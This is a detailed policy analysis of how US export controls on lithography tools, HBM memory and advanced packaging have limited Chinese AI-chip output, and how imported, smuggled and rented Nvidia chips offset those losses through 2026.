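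Sales continued after the window closed. ASML needs a licence for its more advanced immersion machines, but the restrictions cover only part of the range (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*). Many rules also depend on who the buyer is or what it plans to make. IAPS reports that Huawei has used large networks of affiliated companies to get around such rules and obtain immersion machines. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA also sell to China, where their combined revenue was $19 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

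China has therefore probably lost fewer wafers to the DUV controls up to 2026 than the dates of the rules suggest. This is not true of the EUV controls, because China had no stock of EUV machines to draw on.

### What each chip loses

SMIC needs about twice as much silicon as TSMC for the same number of transistors, and Epoch AI expects this difference to last. SMIC's next process, N+4, should raise density by only about 20 percent, from 113 million to 137 million transistors per square millimetre, and TSMC will also have improved its process by then.

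Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. The Ascend 970, expected in late 2028, should be the first Ascend chip with a peak speed near that of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

Tools explain only part of this lag. An Nvidia B300 has 6.75 times the peak 4-bit speed of an Ascend 950. The B300's two dies are close to the maximum size, so it has about twice as much logic silicon as the Ascend. Density adds at most another factor of two, and probably less, because the twofold difference is with Nvidia's Rubin chips, a generation newer than the B300. Together, area and density could explain a factor of up to about four. The rest comes from things such as Nvidia's circuit design, clock speed and power budget. The controls only partly explain the difference in area, since Huawei could choose larger dies and accept the lower yield.

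The limits on chipmaking tools also raise energy use, which H100-equivalents don't measure. The Kirin 9030 is denser than its predecessors but much less efficient than foreign rivals, according to *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026). A less efficient AI chip uses more electricity for the same work and may have to run more slowly to stay cool.

### Tools for making memory

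CXMT has faced somewhat weaker restrictions than SMIC, but it cannot buy EUV machines or various other advanced tools either. Making HBM also requires machines that etch and fill the vertical holes through its layers. Epoch AI lists the filling equipment as export-controlled. It lists Lam Research's etching machines as controlled, but not those of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company. Most machines for cutting and bonding the dies are also uncontrolled.

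No one appears to have estimated how much more HBM CXMT would make with free access to tools. If better tools had raised CXMT's yield from about 25 percent to SK Hynix's 70 percent, a generous assumption, the same wafers would supply 2.8 times as much HBM. Epoch AI forecasts 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese memory in 2026, so the higher yield would allow about 430,000 more chips that year, or 220,000 H100e.

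SK Hynix's yield also reflects long experience, so better tools alone would probably have left CXMT with a lower yield. But CXMT might have started sooner and used more wafers for HBM if the work had gone more smoothly. It would still have had commercial reasons to prefer ordinary memory.

### Miller's counterfactual

IAPS estimates that China will make 1 to 2 percent as many AI chips as American companies in 2026, but this doesn't measure how many chips the controls prevented China from making. If unrestricted access to tools would have tripled China's output, for example, the controls would have cut that output by two-thirds, even though China would still have made only 3 to 6 percent as many chips as American companies without them.

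China's share of advanced wafers is another reason not to attribute its 1 to 2 percent share of AI chips to tool limits alone. The industry association SEMI (2025) put world capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 and expected 1.4 million by 2028, which implies about 1.1 million in 2026. If SMIC has 60,000, China's share of advanced wafers is about 5 percent. Its share of AI chips would then be well below that because memory is scarce, yields are low, its chip designs are weaker and many of the wafers are used for phones. If China has fewer than 20,000 wafers a month, its wafer share is under 2 percent and the gap between the two shares largely disappears.

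Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, gives the boldest published account of a world without the controls in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). SMIC was about to receive its first EUV machine in 2019, and Miller argues that it would probably have bought many more. In his account, the Chinese government would have invested more, Western companies would have invested less because they expected lower profits, and SMIC would have become a far larger producer of advanced AI chips than Samsung, Intel or anyone else except TSMC.

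Miller gives no number of chips. We can infer little about quantity from second place, because TSMC makes so many of the world's AI chips that the runner-up could be far behind.

The assumption about state investment is plausible. Beijing was already trying to replace foreign technology in 2019, and Miller points out that Chinese companies expanded rapidly in older kinds of chips, for which they could buy the tools. But some of the money China has since spent on advanced chips was a response to the controls. Without them, Chinese designers could have kept using TSMC, which would have made an expensive domestic alternative less urgent.

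The time needed to learn to use the machines is a bigger problem for Miller's argument. China had no state-of-the-art chip factory in 2020, according to Brookings (2020). Only TSMC and Samsung could make 5-nanometre chips at the time, and Intel, with decades of experience, expected to need several more years. Buying the machines does not guarantee success either. Samsung has EUV, yet there was little difference between a phone chip made on its newer process and one that SMIC made without EUV. SemiAnalysis blamed Samsung's poor yield for this, but the comparison also shows how capable SMIC's engineers are, which supports Miller's case. With EUV, SMIC might well have been making 5-nanometre chips by the mid-2020s, but matching TSMC's yields on large AI dies would have been much harder.

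The claim about rivals is the weakest for AI chips. A surge in Chinese production can depress rivals' investment when customers have plenty of supply. In 2026 customers were competing for every advanced wafer and memory stack, so TSMC and Samsung would have had little reason to invest less. Even if Western companies had invested less, that would have narrowed China's gap with the United States without adding to China's own compute.

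A rough calculation suggests that EUV could add about 6 million H100e a year to SMIC's output. If SMIC uses 20,000 wafers a month for AI chips and 40 percent of the 910C-size dies work, it makes 7.7 million good dies a year. Those provide about 3.1 million H100e before packaging losses. If EUV raised the yield to 60 percent, Huawei's own target, and doubled the compute in each die, the same wafers would provide 9.2 million H100e.

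But putting all of those dies into 910C-type chips would take 46 million HBM stacks, and China had stockpiled only 13 million before the ban. The 6 million figure therefore holds only without limits on either tools or memory. The memory limit would have been looser in Miller's scenario because CXMT would also have had better tools, but Miller does not say how much HBM CXMT would have made.

Miller also uses a low figure for what China actually produces, citing testimony by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, that Huawei would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues both put the number at about 800,000. Most of those probably contained TSMC dies, so the lower figure may be closer to what Chinese factories could have supported on their own.

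### The 2026 debate over the remaining gaps

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would close several of the gaps in the tool controls. It would ban sales of all immersion DUV machines and certain etching machines to any buyer in China. It would also restrict exports and technical support to every factory run by the Chinese chipmakers SMIC, Huawei, CXMT, Hua Hong and YMTC (Rep. Baumgartner's office, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*). Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. After that, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

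The American Enterprise Institute supports similar measures. It also wants regulators to judge machines by measured capabilities, such as how precisely they line up successive exposures, so that buyers could no longer get a capable machine by promising to make older chips.

The limits on servicing could reduce output sooner than a ban on new sales would. China probably has enough immersion machines already. Even at the target of 100,000 wafers a month that Nikkei reported, its 7-nanometre lines would need roughly 90 to 120 machines, assuming they run at half their theoretical speed. But those machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the work as constant and says ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories. No published estimate shows how quickly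 SMIC's output would fall without that help. Chinese engineers could probably do some of the work, but spare parts might be harder to replace.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, objects to a US bill to restrict ASML's sales. He told parliament that the restrictions go "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do any business in China, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported on 8 December that supporters had attached the bill to the annual US defence bill, but that Senator Ruben Gallego said it was too broad and might have to wait. A delay would give Chinese companies another chance to stockpile. The bill cannot have directly affected how many chips China made in 2026, although fear of it may have led Chinese factories to order machines early.

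### Have the controls helped Chinese industry?

Critics argue that the controls have pushed China to build the industry they were meant to hold back. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that limiting sales would make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. Huawei has set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, and is expanding its own chip factories, which could rival SMIC's capacity by 2026, according to The Decoder's summary of SemiAnalysis's work. SMIC has also gained customers who have no alternative supplier. It ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised its prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*).

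SMIC's finances are weak evidence about AI chips, though, because most of its business is in older processes and its utilisation rate covers the whole company. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reports that third-quarter revenue reached another record of $3.19 billion, but the AI-related products that SMIC credited were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. The article, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also cites industry observers who expect China to keep replacing foreign chips whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls, which would mean the controls no longer drive the effort.

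China has built dominant industries, such as solar panels and electric vehicles, without export controls to spur it on. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* discusses both industries and warns against using a few anecdotes to decide what would have happened with or without controls. Rapid growth at Chinese toolmakers does not prove that the controls caused it, nor does slow growth at SMIC prove that the company would have matched TSMC if it had free access to tools.

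The likely timing of China's own tools supports the case for the controls, at least for this decade. ASML spent 17 years and €6 billion bringing EUV to market, according to IAPS, and Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Chinese tools can replace foreign ones sooner in easier manufacturing steps. SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion machine designed for 28-nanometre chips, which it hopes to use for 7-nanometre chips through repeated exposures. If this works, SMIC would be less vulnerable to a ban on new DUV machines or servicing, but it would still need repeated exposures to print its AI chips, which is slower.

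## Has advanced packaging limited output?

Advanced packaging, which joins logic dies and HBM stacks into a finished chip, has probably limited Huawei's output much less than the shortages of memory and dies. China can still buy most of the machines it needs, and its main supplier of this kind of packaging has grown at least as fast as Ascend production. The clearest loss is from packages that fail, perhaps one in four or five. No published estimate appears to isolate the compute China has lost to packaging controls. Packaging could matter more from about 2027, because Huawei's plans depend on larger packages and, later, on stacked logic dies.

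### How an Ascend is put together

*核心新股周巡礼系列 9* (Chen and Li, 2025), a research note from the Chinese broker Hua'an Securities, describes the main steps at SJ Semiconductor, a packaging company in Jiangsu province. The plant first forms tiny metal bumps on the finished wafer to carry signals and power. It then touches each die with test needles to find the bad ones, since packaging is too expensive to waste on them. After cutting the wafer, it places the good dies on an interposer, which then goes onto a substrate, a small circuit board that connects the chip to the rest of the server.

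The 910C's package is fairly simple. It uses two silicon interposers joined through an organic substrate, according to TrendForce, so each interposer probably carries one logic die and four HBM stacks. Two small interposers are easier to make than one large one, but signals between the two halves take a slower route.

The plant screens out bad dies before packaging, so packaging yield mostly measures later failures such as cracks, warping and failed connections. For the 910C, Grunewald gives a yield of 70 percent, CSIS's industry sources give 75 percent, and Epoch AI assumes 80 percent. The stack-to-chip conversion by Patel and colleagues implies about 98 percent. That is probably a simplification, because they also say they assume lower packaging yields in China than at TSMC or the large packaging companies ASE and Amkor.

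Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of the logic wafer to the packaged chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The estimate does not separate SMIC's part of the delay from the packager's. Slow production delays chips but does not reduce the number eventually made, and in 2026 memory limits Huawei's output more than dies do.

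### Which tools China can still buy

The December 2024 US rules added advanced packaging equipment to the list of tools that need a licence for any buyer in China, CSIS notes, but they left out many packaging machines. The table follows Epoch AI's list of tools for stacking dies. Making HBM and interposers requires several of the same steps.

| Step | Main suppliers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching vertical holes through the silicon | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam Research yes, Tokyo Electron no |
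| Filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Grinding wafers thin | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu | Limited restrictions |
| Cutting wafers into dies | DISCO, Panasonic and others | No |
| Temporary bonding and alignment | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group and others | No |
| Bonding one wafer to another | EV Group | No |
| Bonding single dies to a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
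| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

The controls on equipment for etching and filling vertical holes could limit production of silicon interposers as well as HBM, because both need these holes. But Patel and colleagues report that CXMT can still get leading equipment for making them from Japanese suppliers.

Epoch AI's list does not include thermal-compression bonders, which join the layers of an HBM stack with heat and pressure. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025) cites Chinese media reports from May 2025 that Hanmi, a South Korean maker of these machines, had told Chinese customers it would stop shipments. Patel and colleagues do not think restrictions on Hanmi's machines matter much, because a factory can run older bonders more slowly at little extra cost.

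Sales figures suggest that Chinese companies are buying many of the uncontrolled tools. The Dutch company Besi is the leading maker of hybrid bonding machines. Hybrid bonding joins copper pads directly, so it fits far more connections into the same area than solder bumps can. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal. Besi also sells other equipment, and some Chinese customers may be stockpiling in case of new controls. The Chinese equipment maker Naura introduced its own hybrid bonder in March 2026, but there is no public evidence yet of how well it works in volume production.

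In February 2026, AI Frontiers proposed that the United States restrict hybrid bonders, alignment-measurement tools and plasma dicing machines, and add Chinese packaging companies to the Entity List. The proposals suggest that China could still obtain this equipment at the time. Asia Times describes assembly and packaging as "relatively immune" to American restrictions because China already has a large and capable industry.

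### How much can Chinese companies package?

China's packaging industry has less depth in multi-chip packaging than its long experience suggests. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, which Epoch AI counts as a Chinese strength. But a Huajin Securities note, *盛合晶微（688820.SH） 新股覆盖研究* (Li, 2026), reports that some companies of this type mostly do only the last step of multi-chip packaging, mounting the assembled dies on the substrate. In 2024, SJ Semiconductor alone earned about 85 percent of mainland China's revenue from interposer-based packaging.

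SMIC and JCET founded SJ Semiconductor in 2014. SMIC sold its stake in 2021, which many observers saw as an attempt to shield the company from American restrictions, according to The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026). SMIC and SJ Semiconductor still work closely together. Li lists the Entity List and tighter American rules among SJ Semiconductor's risks. Because the company does so much of the packaging work, cutting off its equipment supply would do more damage than the current controls.

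SJ Semiconductor's revenue from multi-chip packaging rose from 86 million yuan in 2022 to 2.08 billion in 2024, and it earned another 1.78 billion in the first half of 2025. At that rate, its 2025 revenue would be about 70 percent higher than in 2024. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's Ascend shipments to grow by 59 percent over the same period. Revenue is an imperfect measure of capacity, because prices change and the company has other customers, but these figures show no sign that packaging is falling behind chip production.

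There appears to be no published estimate of China's total capacity for interposer-based packaging in 2025 or 2026. The closest available figures are from SJ Semiconductor's expansion plan, in which one project will add 16,000 wafers a month of multi-chip packaging and a second will add 4,000 a month for stacked chips. Li gives each project a three-year investment period. The company raised about 5 billion yuan when it listed in Shanghai in April 2026, according to TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026), and most of the money will go to the first project.

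Huawei would need roughly 7,000 interposer wafers a month in 2026 if all 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects that year were 910Cs and a fifth of packages failed. One logic die and four HBM stacks cover about 1,000 square millimetres, so an interposer for each half of a 910C might measure 1,100 square millimetres, and about 45 would fit on a wafer. The monthly figure is too high, because the Ascend 950 is smaller. The first project alone would provide more than twice what Huawei needs in 2026, though it will also package phone chips and nobody has reported how much of it is running.

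Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* argues that China still cannot produce packaging of the class TSMC provides to Nvidia. SJ Semiconductor says in its prospectus that its interposer packaging is of the same generation as the world leaders'. The company was trying to sell shares, so its claim deserves some suspicion. But the two claims may refer to different sizes of package, and a company can be good at making smaller packages without being able to make the largest ones. TSMC's largest packages in 2026 have 5.5 times the area of the largest possible single die, while each interposer in a 910C probably has only about 1.3 times that area.

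### What is a better yield worth?

When memory is scarce, a failed package matters mainly because Huawei cannot replace the HBM inside it. The table applies different packaging yields to two estimates of the HBM supply in 2026, Grunewald's median of 7 million stacks and Patel and colleagues' forecast of 2 million. It assumes eight stacks per chip and enough logic dies.

| Packaging yield | 910Cs from 7 million stacks | H100e | 910Cs from 2 million stacks |
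|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 440,000 | 350,000 | 125,000 |
| 70% | 610,000 | 490,000 | 175,000 |
| 80% | 700,000 | 560,000 | 200,000 |
| 90% | 790,000 | 630,000 | 225,000 |

The difference between Grunewald's yield and Epoch AI's changes output by about 14 percent. Even raising the yield from 50 to 90 percent changes output by a factor of 1.8, about half as much as the disagreement over memory supply.

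These figures also allow a rough guess at the missing estimate. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 750,000 Ascends with HBM in 2026. If unrestricted tools had raised Chinese packagers' yield that year from 80 percent to 90 percent, Huawei would make about 94,000 more, or roughly 60,000 H100e. If the 950PR's yield rose by the same amount and Huawei could sell the extra chips, the total gain would be about 110,000 H100e. Part of the improvement would have come from experience rather than better tools, so the loss due to controls is probably smaller. By comparison, if China had received another 13 million stacks of foreign HBM and 80 percent had gone to Huawei, the gain would have been about 800,000 H100e.

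This assumes that packagers have enough capacity to assemble every set of parts Huawei can supply. Epoch AI makes the same assumption in its forecasts, and notes that its figures for output from Chinese-made HBM are upper bounds if packaging or logic dies run short before memory does.

### Larger packages

Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. SMIC's next process adds only about 20 percent to transistor density, so most of the gain has to come from more silicon in each package. If nothing else changed, each package would need about 3.3 times as much logic area, or about 2,700 square millimetres instead of 800. Better circuit design or higher clock speeds would reduce the area needed.

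Such a chip might look like the package described in a Huawei patent, which has four logic dies and may be the rumoured Ascend 910D. If it had dies the size of the 910B's and 16 HBM stacks, its silicon would cover about 4,020 square millimetres, according to TrendForce, or twice as much as in a 910C.

Using several small dies in place of a large one is a sensible response to SMIC's defects. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* suggests that smaller dies with advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes. But this shifts risk from making the dies to packaging them. A 910C has ten main parts: two dies and eight memory stacks. If 80 percent of 910C packages work and each part is equally likely to cause a failure, a package with four dies and 16 stacks would have a yield of 64 percent. Huawei would get a fifth less compute from the same memory, and each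 failure would destroy 16 stacks.

Chinese packagers will presumably improve before 2028, so the 64 percent figure is more an illustration of the problem than a forecast. TSMC faces the same difficulty and plans to make packages 14 times the maximum die area by 2028.

### Stacked logic

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack one logic die on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The transistors stay the same size, but two layers hold up to twice as many in the same footprint, and some signals can travel a short distance between layers instead of along a long wire across the die. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031 using its 5-nanometre-class logic.

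The first product is a 2026 phone processor with only its most critical parts in two layers. Huawei reports 54 percent higher density. It also reports 41 percent lower power and a 13 percent higher peak clock speed, but it measured these two gains at different settings, so a phone does not get both at once. Ascend chips will not use the two-layer design until 2030.

Phone chips are a much easier place to start stacking dies. They draw perhaps 10 watts, while an AI chip draws hundreds and has to get rid of the heat through the stack. Their smaller dies also yield better. If 70 percent of phone dies work, about half of random pairs contain two good dies. At the same defect density, 35 percent of Ascend 950 dies would work, so about 12 percent of pairs would be good. For dies of 800 square millimetres, about 1 percent of pairs would be good, even before bonding failures.

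A factory can avoid much of this waste by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones, provided it places them on the wafer individually. When it bonds two whole wafers, it can't choose which dies are paired. Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends most on wafer-to-wafer machines. YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for storage chips, but those are easier to bond because they run cooler and tolerate defects better than logic chips.

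Most of the tools Huawei needs to stack two layers of logic are outside the current controls. Epoch AI expects the restricted tools to matter more when Huawei tries to raise yields or add a third layer. With a third layer, signals have to pass through a middle die, and the factory needs to make more vertical holes. New controls on hybrid bonders could hinder Huawei sooner, but they would have less effect the longer Chinese companies can buy the machines beforehand. Nvidia is expected to sell a chip with stacked logic in 2028, made on a TSMC process that is already far denser than SMIC's.

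## How much of the lost production do foreign chips replace?

When Huawei fails to make a chip, China loses compute only if no foreign chip takes its place. Chinese companies can import finished Nvidia chips under licence, buy smuggled ones, or rent chips in data centres abroad. Licensed imports of roughly 100,000 to 130,000 Nvidia H200s replaced little of Huawei's lost output in 2026. Rented and smuggled chips probably provided more compute, but analysts know much less about them.

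The cost of a component control is therefore:

net loss = lost domestic production − foreign compute that China obtains because of the loss

Foreign chips that Chinese companies would have bought anyway do not count, because they replace nothing.

### Grunewald's forecast by route

In early 2026, Grunewald forecast how much compute China would acquire that year from each source. The forecast is in Nvidia B300-equivalents, based on arithmetic speed, with one B300 equal to about 3.4 H100s. The median was 230,000 for legal imports, 40,000 for domestic production, 20,000 for smuggling and 2,000 for proxy fabrication, in which a foreign foundry makes chips for a front company, as TSMC did when it made Huawei's dies for Sophgo. The median for the total was 320,000, with a 90 percent interval from 150,000 to 600,000.

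The four medians add up to only 292,000 because each route has a small chance of supplying far more than its median. Suppose two independent routes each have a 60 percent chance of supplying 10 units and a 40 percent chance of supplying 100. Each median is 10, so the medians add up to 20. But there is a 64 percent chance that at least one route supplies 100, so the median total is 110. Grunewald's estimates are less extreme than this example, but the effect is the same.

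### What happened to the H200

Most of the forecast depended on the US decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. President Trump announced the decision on 8 December 2025, and the new rule took effect on 15 January 2026, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced Computing Commodities to China and Macau* (2026). The chips first had to pass through the United States for laboratory tests, and they incurred a 25 percent tariff there.

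The rule also limited volume. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters had to show that the processing performance they sent to China would not exceed half of what they shipped to American customers. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that this limit would allow about 890,000 chips. Grunewald's 230,000 B300-equivalents equal about 780,000 H200s, so the forecast assumed that Chinese companies would use most of the allowance.

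The United States had approved up to 100,000 H200s for each Chinese company, but ByteDance and Tencent had each received only about 10,000 by late August, according to iFeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). Nvidia said H200 sales to China made up less than 1 percent of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended in July, or less than $890 million.

Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the next quarter and then stopped. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report, attributes the figure to Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that Kress said Nvidia would stop shipping China licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, and expected no revenue from them. The $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of $107.6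 billion that quarter.

Nvidia did not say how many chips this was. Smuggling cases collected by Epoch AI imply a manufacturer's price of about $25,000 per H100. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, and the previous quarter's sales would add at most 36,000. H200s probably cost more, so the true number may be lower. Even so, the total is similar to the number of H800s that Chinese companies bought in 2022 and 2023. The table compares it with earlier legal purchases of Nvidia chips, using ChinaTalk's figures.

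| Nvidia chip | Legal sales to China ended | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | April 2025 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |
| H200 | Halted by November 2026 | 100,000 to 130,000 | 100,000 to 130,000 |

iFeng reports that only small batches of H200s had received clearance but does not say which government's clearance was missing. Beijing seems more likely to have held the chips back, because Washington had already approved much larger purchases. China also restricted H20 imports in 2025 after the United States lifted its export ban, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). If Beijing did block the H200s, China gave up that compute by choice.

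The 100,000 to 130,000 H200s are equivalent to 30,000 to 40,000 B300s, about a sixth of Grunewald's median for legal imports. Correcting only that figure would lower the forecast for all routes to about 100,000 B300 equivalents, below the bottom of Grunewald's 90 percent interval. But the forecast for domestic production now looks much too low. It is equivalent to about 170,000 Ascend 910Cs, while Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends of various types. Much of the difference comes from chips with stockpiled HBM and from the 950PR, which needs none.

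| Route | Grunewald's median (B300-equivalents) | With later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 230,000 | 30,000 to 40,000 |
| Domestic production | 40,000 | About 320,000 |
| Smuggling | 20,000 | No newer estimate |
| Proxy fabrication | 2,000 | No newer estimate |
| Total | 320,000 | About 375,000 |

The updated figure for domestic production converts Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei and adds 25% for other Chinese designers. The updated total is a simple sum of the routes, with Grunewald's figures kept for the last two. It is close to the original forecast only because China imported far fewer chips than Grunewald expected and made far more, and these two large errors nearly cancel out.

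IAPS's estimate of what the H200s could have added has a similar problem. IAPS calculates that 890,000 H200s would raise China's total processing power by over 250 percent over a projected 2026 baseline. That implies a baseline of at most about 360,000 H100e, but Epoch AI's forecast implies that Chinese companies will make about 1.1 million H100e in 2026 alone. The full allowance of H200s would have equaled about 80 percent of that output.

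The smaller number of foreign chips that arrived can still matter to the companies that received them. IAPS estimates that DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e of AI chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. By comparison, ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100e in all the 910Bs and 910Cs Huawei has supplied. Selling controlled chips is legal within China, so smugglers can sell them openly once they are across the border.

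Epoch AI estimates the amount in two ways. The first starts with chips that leave the legal supply chain. Public allegations from 2024 and 2025 total about 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for nine-tenths of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Most of the allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore reduces the total, then scales it up, assuming that only about a quarter of smuggling is publicly known. The median result is 530,000 H100e.

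The other method starts with vendors inside China. Epoch AI puts the likely number of vendors in 2024 at 38 to 150 and assumes each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Values near the middle of those ranges on a logarithmic scale, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, give about 120,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips go through such vendors, which raises the total to nearly 150,000. Adding a similar calculation for 2025 gives a median of 700,000 H100e for the two years.

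The two estimates are close, but both depend on a very rough guess. Epoch AI puts the detection rate between 10 and 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. That range alone changes the first estimate by a factor of eight. Sales per vendor in the second estimate vary by a factor of about 60. Some of the same chips may also appear in both sets of evidence.

ChinaTalk's lower estimate of 452,000 H100e is not fully independent either, because its 2024 figure comes from a study that Epoch AI also used for much of its vendor model. Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote that study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The two estimates differ most for 2025, when ChinaTalk counts 216,000 smuggled chips, totaling 312,000 H100e, and Epoch AI counts 280,000, totaling 480,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that about half of that year's smuggled chips were from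 Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell generation.

Grunewald's forecast of 20,000 B300-equivalents for 2026 equals about 70,000 H100e, a small fraction of either estimate for 2025. It looks low, because Chinese companies could not legally buy enough H200s to explain such a large fall. However, American investigators have disrupted several large smuggling operations, and nobody appears to have published a count for 2026.

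Smuggling is also an expensive way to replace the missing Ascend chips. Epoch AI notes that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese company with a fixed budget gets fewer chips. ChinaTalk adds that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, which may make the clusters harder to keep running.

### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Renting lets a Chinese company use the newest Nvidia chips without owning them or bringing them into China. Since November 2023, American rules have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. The US government repeated this in guidance in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a non-Chinese company could generally buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

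ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 1.03 million H100e this way, with a 90 percent interval from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate includes known projects, such as a large cluster for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and an allowance for unreported ones. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba.

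The distance to China matters little when this compute is used for training, because the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use it for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but that objection seems weak. One reader of the article suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

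The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this route. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips, but gives no estimate of how much compute the rule will affect. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will provide companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million TPP. That equals about 760 H100s or 220 B300s, far fewer than are needed to train a leading model. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a connected cluster among several buildings.

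The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts using them for Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, though many American-owned buyers are exempt.

Because of the 90 days, the rule probably removed little rented compute in 2026. The loss in 2027 could be large, depending on how many licences the US government grants and how well it can check who uses the chips. Investors are already reassessing the risk in Malaysia, which attracted 123.5 billion ringgit in data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*).

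### How much compute does China have?

ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate, based on counting chips, totals 2.8 million H100e, though the companion article gives 2.7 million. The total breaks down by source as follows.

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
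| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

About two-thirds of this compute comes from foreign chips, so even a large percentage loss in domestic production would have reduced the total by a much smaller percentage. Chips that TSMC made for Huawei count as domestic here.

The companion article's demand-side total, also 2.8 million, starts from the 558,000 H100e that Chinese AI companies need at minimum. Training accounts for 128,000 of that. The other 430,000 is for running models. That work would take 237,000 H100e if the chips ran continuously, but they are busy only about 55 percent of the time.

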